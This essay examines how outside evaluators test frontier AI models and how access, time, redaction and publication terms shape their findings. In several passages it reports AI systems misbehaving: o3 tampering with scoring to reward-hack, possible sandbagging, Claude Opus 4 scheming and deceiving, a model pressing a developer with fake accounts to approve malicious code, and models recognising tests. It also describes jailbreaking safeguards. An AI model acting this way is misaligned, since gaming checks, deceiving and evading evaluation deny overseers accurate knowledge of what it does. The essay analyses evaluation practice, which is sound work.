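The most ambitious authorised project began in 2020, when Facebook invited outside academics to study its effects on that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of NYU led the academic team. The academics took no payment from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Company researchers helped choose the questions and design the studies, and only they could work with users' raw data.

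Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, assessed it in *Independence by Permission* (2023). He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the arrangement should be a model for future work. In his view, Meta (formerly Facebook) had too much influence over what the academics studied and how. The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them how its systems worked, and could not ask about things they did not know existed.

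One of the first papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), reported an experiment that only the company could have run. For three months around the election, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. Their political attitudes barely changed, but they saw more content from untrustworthy sources than the control group, who kept the algorithm. A reader could easily conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

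Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged that reading in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). After the vote, Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about electoral fraud. Bagchi and colleagues found that these changes reduced the misinformation the control group saw. For example, if untrustworthy sources normally made up 4% of what people saw with the algorithm and 4.5% with posts in chronological order, and the emergency changes cut only the first figure, to 3%, the algorithm's apparent benefit would triple from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

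Guess and colleagues stood by their experiment, and they had warned in their paper that the results came from an unusual period and might not hold at other times. Facebook had also discussed the emergency measures publicly in November 2020. But readers couldn't tell from the paper's general warning that the company was changing the algorithm during the test, or in which direction this would push the results.

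Developers often object that outsiders tested an unrepresentative version of a product. Here outsiders raised that objection, with good reason, to a study run with the company's help. The experiment started in late September, so comparing the two groups before and after the main changes would help test the objection. If the algorithm's advantage was much smaller in October than in November, the emergency measures would probably explain much of that advantage. Bagchi and colleagues could not make this comparison without the experiment's data.

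### Rules against testing AI systems

People who test AI systems without an invitation also risk breaking the developer's terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent safety research, and that companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws. Researchers were not allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get the model to ignore its safeguards), even to assess threats to national security. Yet OpenAI advises evaluators to test safeguards with the strongest credible attack. Evaluators who follow that advice without an invitation could lose their accounts.

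Losing an account does more damage to AI research than to most research on social media. Most chatbot output is private, so testers cannot scrape it, although Grok's public images were an exception. NYU's extension kept working after Facebook suspended its makers' accounts, but a tester without an account cannot send a chatbot any prompts. Volunteers could donate their conversations, which would help measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. Few of those conversations would contain a skilled attack, though, so they would be a poor test of safeguards.

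Bans can also leave a study incomplete. The film artist Reid Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2024 that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned Southen while he was collecting examples of the generator reproducing scenes from well-known films. Testers can open new accounts under other names, but this may make it harder to prove which settings they used, and the developer can accuse them of deception.

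Developers have a fair argument for banning some testers. Account bans are a safeguard, and a real attacker who sent 50 dangerous requests might lose his account before getting a useful answer. Exempting testers from bans could therefore make the product look easier to misuse than it is. To address this, the developer could let the tests continue and record when it would have banned an ordinary user. The evaluator could then report both what the model did and how far an attacker would probably have got.

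### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have some protection through company promises, established rules for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection for AI testing.

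*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes legal and technical protections for outside researchers. Developers would promise not to sue people who tested in good faith and followed rules for reporting what they found. A criminal who claimed to be a researcher would gain little, because this protection would depend on what he had done. Automated systems could still suspend researchers' accounts, so the technical protections would let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance and give anyone who was suspended a fair appeal.

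If the developer vouched for researchers, it could admit those whose methods suited it, with the biasing effect that Holman and Bruner simulated. An independent body would be less likely to do this, but it would still have to reject some applicants, and people without a university affiliation might struggle to get approval.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the idea by proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security holes, and a shared system for passing reports between companies. Sharing reports would be useful because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. The standard form would also make developers' objections easier to check if it recorded the model version, settings and prompts from the start.

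Developers were slow to protect outside testers. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. But in February 2025 Stanford HAI reported that none of the seven major developers its researchers reviewed offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Some paid people who found security flaws, but few encouraged safety research or gave researchers concrete protection.

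Developers have been more willing to pay for narrow tests on their own terms. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This let skilled testers attack the safeguards with permission, but the public would learn what they found only if OpenAI agreed.

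In 2021, Edelson asked Congress for a legal safe harbour to protect people who collect data from social media platforms. This protection would not depend on each company's goodwill. She acknowledged that it would not directly give researchers any data, and she wanted a separate law requiring platforms to publish all the ads they run.

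## Reading the results of tests done before a model's release

Evaluators who work with a developer's permission are unlikely to lose their accounts, and some can test a model weeks before its release. In exchange, they accept the developer's conditions on what they test, how long they have and what they may publish. The developer can later cite these conditions to discount a bad result, and the conditions can also make a good result look stronger than it is.

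The developer invites an evaluator and agrees with her on a subject to test, such as cyberattacks. It supplies a checkpoint, often from before training has finished, and decides whether to leave the safeguards on. The evaluator gets a set number of days for testing and some background information, such as the developer's own test results. The developer reviews her written findings. It then usually publishes a summary in its own report on the model, called a system card or model card, and she may publish a longer version.

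| Step | How it can weaken a bad result | How it can inflate a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The developer can point to other invited evaluators who found no problem | The developer can choose subjects on which it expects the model to do well |
| Checkpoint | The developer can say that later training fixed the fault | Later training may add a fault that nobody outside has looked for |
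| Safeguards | If they were off, the developer can say that the public would not get the same answers | If they were on, refusals may have hidden what the model can do |
| Days allowed | A hurried test is more likely to contain mistakes | The evaluator may run out of time before she finds a failure |
| Information | The evaluator may not know about protections that reduce the risk | She may not know where to look |
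| Review of the text | The developer may remove details that make the finding convincing | The developer may remove the finding |
| Publication | The developer can add explanations that the evaluator has no space to answer | "Found nothing in two weeks" can become "confirmed our assessment" |

Outsiders can test a closed model before release only if its developer invites them, because only the developer has a copy. METR's *Evaluation reports* labels each report as a "Partnership" or as having "No company involvement". Of the 11 reports it lists from September 2024 to November 2025, eight were partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers had already released for anyone to download.

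Developers sometimes invite outsiders to review the developer's own tests instead of testing the model themselves. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one such case. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI trained it further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations outside the major developers have the necessary infrastructure. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. This is a sensible use of reviewers, but they can judge only the evidence the developer shows them.

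### METR's 15 days with o3

Before OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI gave METR some of its own test results and some context for interpreting them. According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take a human about an hour and a half, with 50% reliability. o3 did better than other public models and better than METR had projected from earlier trends. METR did not think the results indicated a significant risk of catastrophe.

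METR's hour-and-a-half estimate for o3 is more likely to be too low than too high, as is usual for ability scores from limited tests. METR also scored successful reward hacks as failures, which removed one possible source of exaggeration. OpenAI would therefore have had little reason to cite the 15-day test to dismiss the finding that o3 was unusually capable. The short test gives more reason to doubt the reassuring conclusion about catastrophe, because METR might have missed something that would change it.

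METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but according to OpenAI's summary, sandbagging would not necessarily be detectable there. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is sandbagging, and that sandbagging would show in its outputs only 10% of the time, finding nothing there would lower the chance only to about 28%. According to the summary, detecting sandbagging reliably will probably require access to a model's internal reasoning.

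The summary also warns that testing a model after training gives only limited assurance that it is safe, and suggests testing during development as well. A developer that publishes such caveats can hardly claim that METR cleared the model.

Averages can also hide problems. METR found that o3 attempted reward hacking in about 1% of all task attempts. But on one task, making a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 40%, but the 21% is still more relevant than the 1% to a customer who wants faster code.

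Clean results from small samples are weak evidence too. Pattern Labs, a security company that also tested o3 for OpenAI, reported that the model solved none of four hard hacking challenges. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all four about one time in five. Pattern Labs relied on more than those four challenges when it concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

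According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. A former technical employee criticised testing checkpoints instead of final models, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. According to the system card, OpenAI gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but METR tested earlier checkpoints. OpenAI could support its answer by publishing results from the same tests on both versions.

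### Apollo's advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

A month later, a more serious disagreement arose over another checkpoint, an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test for scheming. Apollo found that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

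Anthropic printed this advice in the model's system card. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticised for publishing system cards late or not at all. A company that publishes nothing avoids this kind of dispute, so a reader who holds the dispute against Anthropic should also give it credit for the disclosure.

Anthropic accepted most of the finding. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour in the early version, and it called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". But it argued that the behaviour came mainly from a fault it had since corrected. The early version was too willing to follow system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) when they were harmful. Anthropic had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause of the problem, which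 took several changes to training to correct. It also objected that Apollo's scenarios were artificial, because most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and some used invented company names such as "SocialMedia Co."

Anthropic admitted that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it believed that the final model now behaved roughly like other models already in use. The obvious way to check was to rerun Apollo's tests on the released version.

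Apollo did so with Anthropic's permission and published the results in June 2025 in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming*. Some scenarios gave the model only a goal, such as increasing the use of renewable energy, or no goal at all. Others added a "strong nudge" to the goal, telling the model that nothing else mattered.

| Setting | Change from the early version to the released one |
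|---|---|
| No nudge | Scheming roughly halved, with five tasks improving and one getting worse |
| Strong nudge | No significant change, with four tasks improving and three getting worse |

Anthropic was therefore right that later training had changed the model's behaviour. But correcting the model's obedience to system prompts made the least difference where the instructions were strongest. If obedience had been the main cause of the scheming, the correction should have made the most difference there. Perhaps it covered only harmful instructions, and promoting renewable energy isn't harmful. Even without a nudge, the released model schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, so it is hard to accept that its behaviour in these scenarios was in line with other models, at least Anthropic's own.

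Apollo also became less sure of its advice, and after the rerun it was still uncertain whether the advice had been appropriate or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model, what protections Anthropic would add, or which of the company's safety levels the model fell under. It said better advice would have been to investigate the cause and do more safety training before deployment. Anthropic had done further training, so that advice would have left less to dispute. The two could still have disagreed about how much improvement was enough, but Apollo could have settled that in advance by naming an acceptable rate on the same tests.

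The rerun used the same scenarios, so it could not resolve Anthropic's complaint that they were artificial. To resolve it, Apollo would need to test the final model with the kinds of instructions that real businesses write. Apollo would also need to rule out that the model behaved better because it recognised a test. Apollo found that models wrote that they were in a test, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of cases, but a model might recognise a test without writing that it had.

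A similar disagreement arose in October 2026. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Removing the clues that reveal the test, a few at a time, would be more useful than repeating it unchanged, since a model that recognises the test will pass again. If the newer models behave worse as the test becomes more realistic, detecting the test probably explains at least part of their improvement.

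### Whether anyone tested the final safeguards

Safeguards can change even later than the model, because a developer can add a filter without retraining. It therefore matters which part of a product an evaluator tested. The UK institute, or AISI, found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. The simulated network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out, so the result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 could attack a poorly defended network, but weaker evidence that it could get past a company's security staff. The result also can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a customer from using the model this way.

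In the institute's safeguards test, its experts got GPT-5.5 to help with every malicious query. If a developer changes its safeguards after such a test, it can fairly say that the finding describes an earlier setup. But it then has no outside evidence that the new setup works, unless the evaluator can test that one too. For o3, OpenAI gave the UK institute only "an early version of the safeguards". It would be accurate to say that the institute had tested o3's safeguards, but this would not show that anyone outside OpenAI had tested the ones customers got.

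Outsiders can check the final safeguards after release, because the safeguards then apply to anyone with an account. The outsiders would need the developer to promise not to ban them, and the public would already be using the product.

### How practice differs between companies

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared outside testing at eight companies. It found no mention of such testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The other five varied widely:

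| Company and model | Deepest access given | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version trained not to refuse, without filters | Two to three weeks | Evaluators may publish pre-release results after company review |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An early version, through an interface | No figure | Evaluators may publish after company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box access without filters | Three to five weeks | Google's staff write the reports |
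| xAI, Grok 4 | A version trained not to refuse, without filters | More than five weeks | Evaluators may publish after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version trained not to refuse, without filters | No figure | Evaluators may publish freely after release |

Much of this information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey. xAI appears to give the longest access, but it did not name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them whether this is true. The table also shows the best access any evaluator received, which may be far better than usual. METR had 15 days with o3, similar to the "two to three weeks" for GPT-5, but the UK institute got its early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, only a week before the release. A company that mentions no outside testing may still have arranged some.

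Google's arrangement gives outside testers the least control over how the public learns of their findings. The testers choose their own methods, but Google doesn't name the testers, and its staff rate how serious the results are before writing them up. If a tester thought a failure was severe and Google rated it as minor, readers couldn't tell that the two disagreed.

Outsiders tested the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled "Preview 05-06". Developers often let the public try a preview before they declare a model finished, so "tested before release" can describe a test that began when the public was already using some version. To resolve a dispute about the timing, readers would need to know when the evaluator got access, when the public could first use any version, and when the company declared the model finished.

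OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. The results could therefore inform OpenAI's decision to sell the model, but not its earlier decision to use it internally.

Anthropic seems to have narrowed the gap between early and final versions that caused problems with Opus 4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluators gave Anthropic summaries of their early findings so that it could reproduce them and compare the results with its own investigations of both versions. This is better than having no results for the final model, though the developer still does the checking.

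### The dispute over who tests American models first

Governments can also decide who gets to test a model. In September 2026 Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad.

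On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

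A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Until that month, however, the UK institute had typically tested models before release. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or earlier American reviews had finished soon enough to leave the institute time to do its own tests.

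The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the US government had reversed its request. Representatives for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The reported change allows companies to share models early but doesn't require them to. The UK institute published work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late September and on Mythos 5 in October, but it can study models after release, so these publications don't prove that it had early access. The British government was reportedly preparing to call for international regulation of AI (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

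The American request had a reasonable motive, since a model that is good at finding security flaws could help attackers, and a government may want to fix its own systems before more people get the model. But access is still selective when a government chooses who gets it. American agencies may focus on threats to American systems and look less carefully for other problems. The UK institute's study found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If the only agencies with early access don't look for such behaviour, people may learn of it only after the model is in use.

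US officials' influence went beyond testing. In July, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A British test missing from this period may be weak evidence about the model, because the developer may have refused access at a government's request. A developer's own decision to refuse can suggest that it expects a bad result, but a refusal at a government's request is much weaker evidence of that. It still leaves the public with one fewer independent check.

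### Questions to ask about an "externally tested" model

Developers often reduce all these details to a sentence. In the report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment". METR might have reached the same conclusion independently, or it might just have found nothing that contradicted it. These questions would help a reader tell how much the sentence is worth:

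- Which claim did the outsiders test? Anthropic's sentence is about AI research. The same summary raises Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and the sentence about METR does not cover that estimate.
- Did they run their own tests, repeat the developer's, or read its results?
- Which version did they test, and has anyone repeated the most important tests on the released one?
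- Which safeguards were on? Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a test of how easily people can misuse one would not apply to the other.
- How many days did they have, and did they stop because they had finished or because their time was up?
- What information or access did they ask for and not get?
- Who chose them, and did anyone else ask to test the model and get turned down?
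- Could they have published a bad result in their own words? If they have published a report, it is worth checking whether they put the conclusion as strongly as the developer did.

Even if those questions go unanswered, readers have more reason to trust a company's account of outside tests when it names the evaluator. METR, for example, can publicly object if Anthropic misdescribes its findings, provided their agreement allows it.

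## Agreeing the terms of access before testing begins

The terms of a test affect how much readers can learn from its result, because a favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have stopped an unfavourable one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's report for METR. The terms let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known that the review existed.

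*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The table lists twelve terms that an agreement should settle to limit later objections, whether from the developer after a bad result or from sceptics after a good one.

| Term | Later objection it prevents | What the developer gives up |
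|---|---|---|
| Claim to be tested | The finding is about something the developer never claimed | The freedom to reinterpret its claim |
| Model access | The evaluator used the wrong version or settings | An early copy, perhaps without safeguards |
| Information | She did not know about other protections | Some trade secrets and known weaknesses |
| Time | She rushed | Staff time, and possibly an earlier release |
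| Choice of staff | The testers were unqualified, or the developer picked friendly ones | The power to turn away critics |
| Payment | The developer paid for a good result | The power to reward one |
| Confidentiality | The evaluator leaked secrets, or the developer trained on her questions | The right to keep the whole test secret |
| Developer's review | Nobody asked the developer to check the facts | The chance to save its corrections for the press |
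| Redaction | The missing passages would change the conclusion | The power to delete embarrassing results |
| Publication | The developer buried other bad results | Its veto |
| Escalation | Senior managers never heard about the problem | Control over what its board hears |
| Protection from retaliation | The evaluator was afraid to criticise | The threat of lawsuits or lost work |

### The claim and the access needed to test it

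According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that bears on a model's safety and can be tested with evidence. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building whole assessments around verifying or falsifying such claims. It helps to agree in advance what result would count against the claim. The evaluator should also keep some time for an open search, because a precise claim covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

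Once the parties have a claim to test, they can work out what access the test requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. It then proposes three access levels. These are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

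| Level | Model access | Information | Matching words in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the test |

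The match with the code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they expect that it may change. Under this interpretation, a developer that gives an evaluator only black-box access and minimal information could say that it follows "best practice", a term that suggests much more generous access.

To see how the levels affect a test, suppose a developer claims its model is worse than expert biologists at working out why a laboratory procedure failed, a skill that could also help someone make a biological weapon. The experts average 50% on a set of 200 questions.

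At AL1, the evaluator sends the questions to the version that customers will get. The model answers 60 correctly, gets 50 wrong and refuses 90. Its real score could be anywhere from 30% to 75%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly, so the test can't settle the claim. The developer could easily solve this problem by lending her a version trained not to refuse, which Charnock and colleagues still count as black-box access. If that version scores 42%, the claim would seem to be true.

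At AL3, the evaluator can also train the model a little more on harmless questions in the same format. Its score rises to 58%, which suggests that ordinary prompts had not shown its full ability. But she can also inspect the training data, and she finds 20 of her questions there with their answers. The model got all 20 right. Without them, it scores 96 out of 180, or 53%, and allowing for sampling error, the true figure is between about 46% and 61%. The model is roughly as good as the experts, so the developer should withdraw its claim.

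In this example, deeper access to the model raised the estimate of danger, and better information then lowered it. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both underestimates and overestimates. A developer that fears an exaggerated result therefore has its own reason to share information.

The length of access can matter as much as the level of access. The taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues ranges from no time before release to more than 20 working days. With more time, an evaluator can find faults in her own test and run it again. The agreement should also let her keep using the same version of the model after the developer has replaced it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the test when the developer disputes the result.

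### The Forum's standard, and who does the testing

Evaluators have tried to standardise these terms so that they don't have to negotiate each one alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page records that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI models, founded the Forum and chairs it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to develop AEF-1, has described how it applies the standard's main clauses:

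- **Access and resources.** AEF-1 requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, its public report says so.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. SecureBio takes money to cover the cost of some tests, but never money that depends on the results.
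- **Autonomy.** The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. Developers see SecureBio's reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information.
- **Transparency.** The evaluator explains the methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. SecureBio includes the tools and settings, the dates of access, and how any shortage of resources affected its judgement.
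- **Sensitive information.** The evaluator can withhold material that is dangerous or that belongs to the developer. SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance, and it says whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's clause on conflicts of interest has many gaps. The checklist only covers people on the evaluation who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so a tester who left the company last month can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet METR answered no to the checklist question. METR did not hide the talks, which Bak-Coleman found in METR's own list of disclosures. AEF-1 also has a general requirement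 to disclose relevant conflicts, which a careful evaluator would take to include a possible job, but a less careful one could follow the checklist and leave it out. Adding questions about past jobs and pending offers would fix this with almost no extra work.

AEF-1 also doesn't ban control by a competitor, but it requires the evaluator to disclose any stake a competitor owns. Goodfire, one of the companies OpenAI chose for its November 2026 pilot assessments, had taken investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Goodfire published a harsh finding, OpenAI would struggle to dismiss it as a rival's work, because it chose Goodfire after the investment was public. Other readers could still reasonably wonder about the stake. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes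 its terms for conflicts of interest in these pilots, including cooling-off periods.

A developer has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets. But if it can reject testers without explanation, it can keep out its critics. The agreement could allow rejections only on stated grounds, such as a failed security check, and let the evaluator report how many people the developer rejected.

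Payment is harder to settle, because thorough testing costs money and the developer often has the most to spend. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Confidentiality, review and redaction

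Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer who obtains an evaluator's private test questions could undermine the test. SecureBio guards against this by keeping one set of questions entirely to itself and checking whether models do worse on it than on the questions it shares. It gives developers summary scores so that they can't train a model to pass particular questions, and it forbids them to train on any of its tests.

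Withholding the test questions from the developer protects a good result from the suspicion that the model had memorised the answers, but it makes a bad result harder for the developer to check, because the developer can't tell whether some of the questions were faulty. The agreement could name a neutral expert to examine the questions in a dispute, or require the evaluator to give the developer a random sample of the questions and then stop using them.

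The developer's review should catch factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. The access terms could require the developer to send its corrections in writing by a fixed date and let the evaluator publish any she rejects, with her reasons. Readers would then have good reason to discount an objection that the developer could have raised during the review but only made later to the press.

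METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction rights can affect a report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

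These terms are better for readers than the veto in the earlier review, because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it could plausibly mean several things. A second evaluator who had seen the same material could say whether she agreed with METR's interpretation. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version or a summary.

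### Time to fix problems before publication

In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
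2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak promptly to the company's board, and they publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding even then.
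5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

OpenAI published its own priorities and principles four days later. According to Constantin, they cover four areas of work, including checks on the company's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. They would also test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks.

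OpenAI and the Forum both want evaluators to reach their own conclusions, and both want more than one organisation involved. But OpenAI expects assessors to divide the work by expertise. If each part goes to only one organisation, no two will examine the same evidence, so the disagreements the Forum wants to see in public may never arise. The two proposals also differ on access. OpenAI proposes grey-box access for the work on safeguards, while the Forum wants evaluators to see whatever the company's own senior risk assessors can see.

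The most important difference is over publication. OpenAI wants developers to have a period to fix problems before the evaluator publishes, and to be able to request redactions. The Forum's letter includes no such period. It would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and would set a time limit on the redaction process. Even under those rules, Anthropic could perhaps have justified its redactions of METR's evidence as protecting intellectual property.

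Suppose an evaluator finds a way past a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks. If she publishes the method at once, attackers can use it, so both documents would let her withhold it. The Forum's terms would let her announce that the filter had failed, whereas OpenAI's would give the company time to repair it first. Waiting does the public little harm if the product is not yet on sale, but if it is, customers rely on a broken filter without knowing it. Even an announcement without details, however, could encourage attackers to look for the flaw.

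The case for delaying publication is much weaker when nobody can exploit the failure. If a product fails to alert parents to a child's messages about suicide, keeping the fault secret does not protect the child, and parents who know about it can watch more closely. An agreement could therefore allow a repair period only for failures an attacker could use.

A repair period can also give the developer a new objection about access. By the time the report comes out, the developer can truthfully say that the evaluator tested an outdated version, as Google did after the US Government Accountability Office's tests. To prevent this, the agreement could fix the length of the period, perhaps at 45 days, and let the evaluator test the repaired version before the period ends. She would then publish the results for both versions. If the repair wasn't ready by the last day, she could still publish that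 day.

### Escalation and retaliation

A delay is less worrying if someone with the power to act already knows about the problem. The Forum wants evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other oversight bodies. This stops a manager from withholding a serious finding until after a release, and the board from later claiming that nobody had told it. The agreement should name whom the evaluator can contact, because an outsider may not know who has the authority to halt a launch.

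A contract can't easily prevent some forms of retaliation. The parties can rule out lawsuits over reasonable methods, and a funder other than the developer can promise to keep paying after a harsh report. But the developer can still retaliate by not inviting the evaluator back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this, and such retaliation would be hard to prove because the developer can always say it preferred someone else's expertise. The parties can partly address the problem by agreeing on access to the next three models before the evaluator has reported on the first. This would reduce the developer's flexibility but give the evaluator less to fear from writing an honest report.

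### How much confidence an audit can support

Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what the developer hands over. Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. An auditor needs more access at each higher level.

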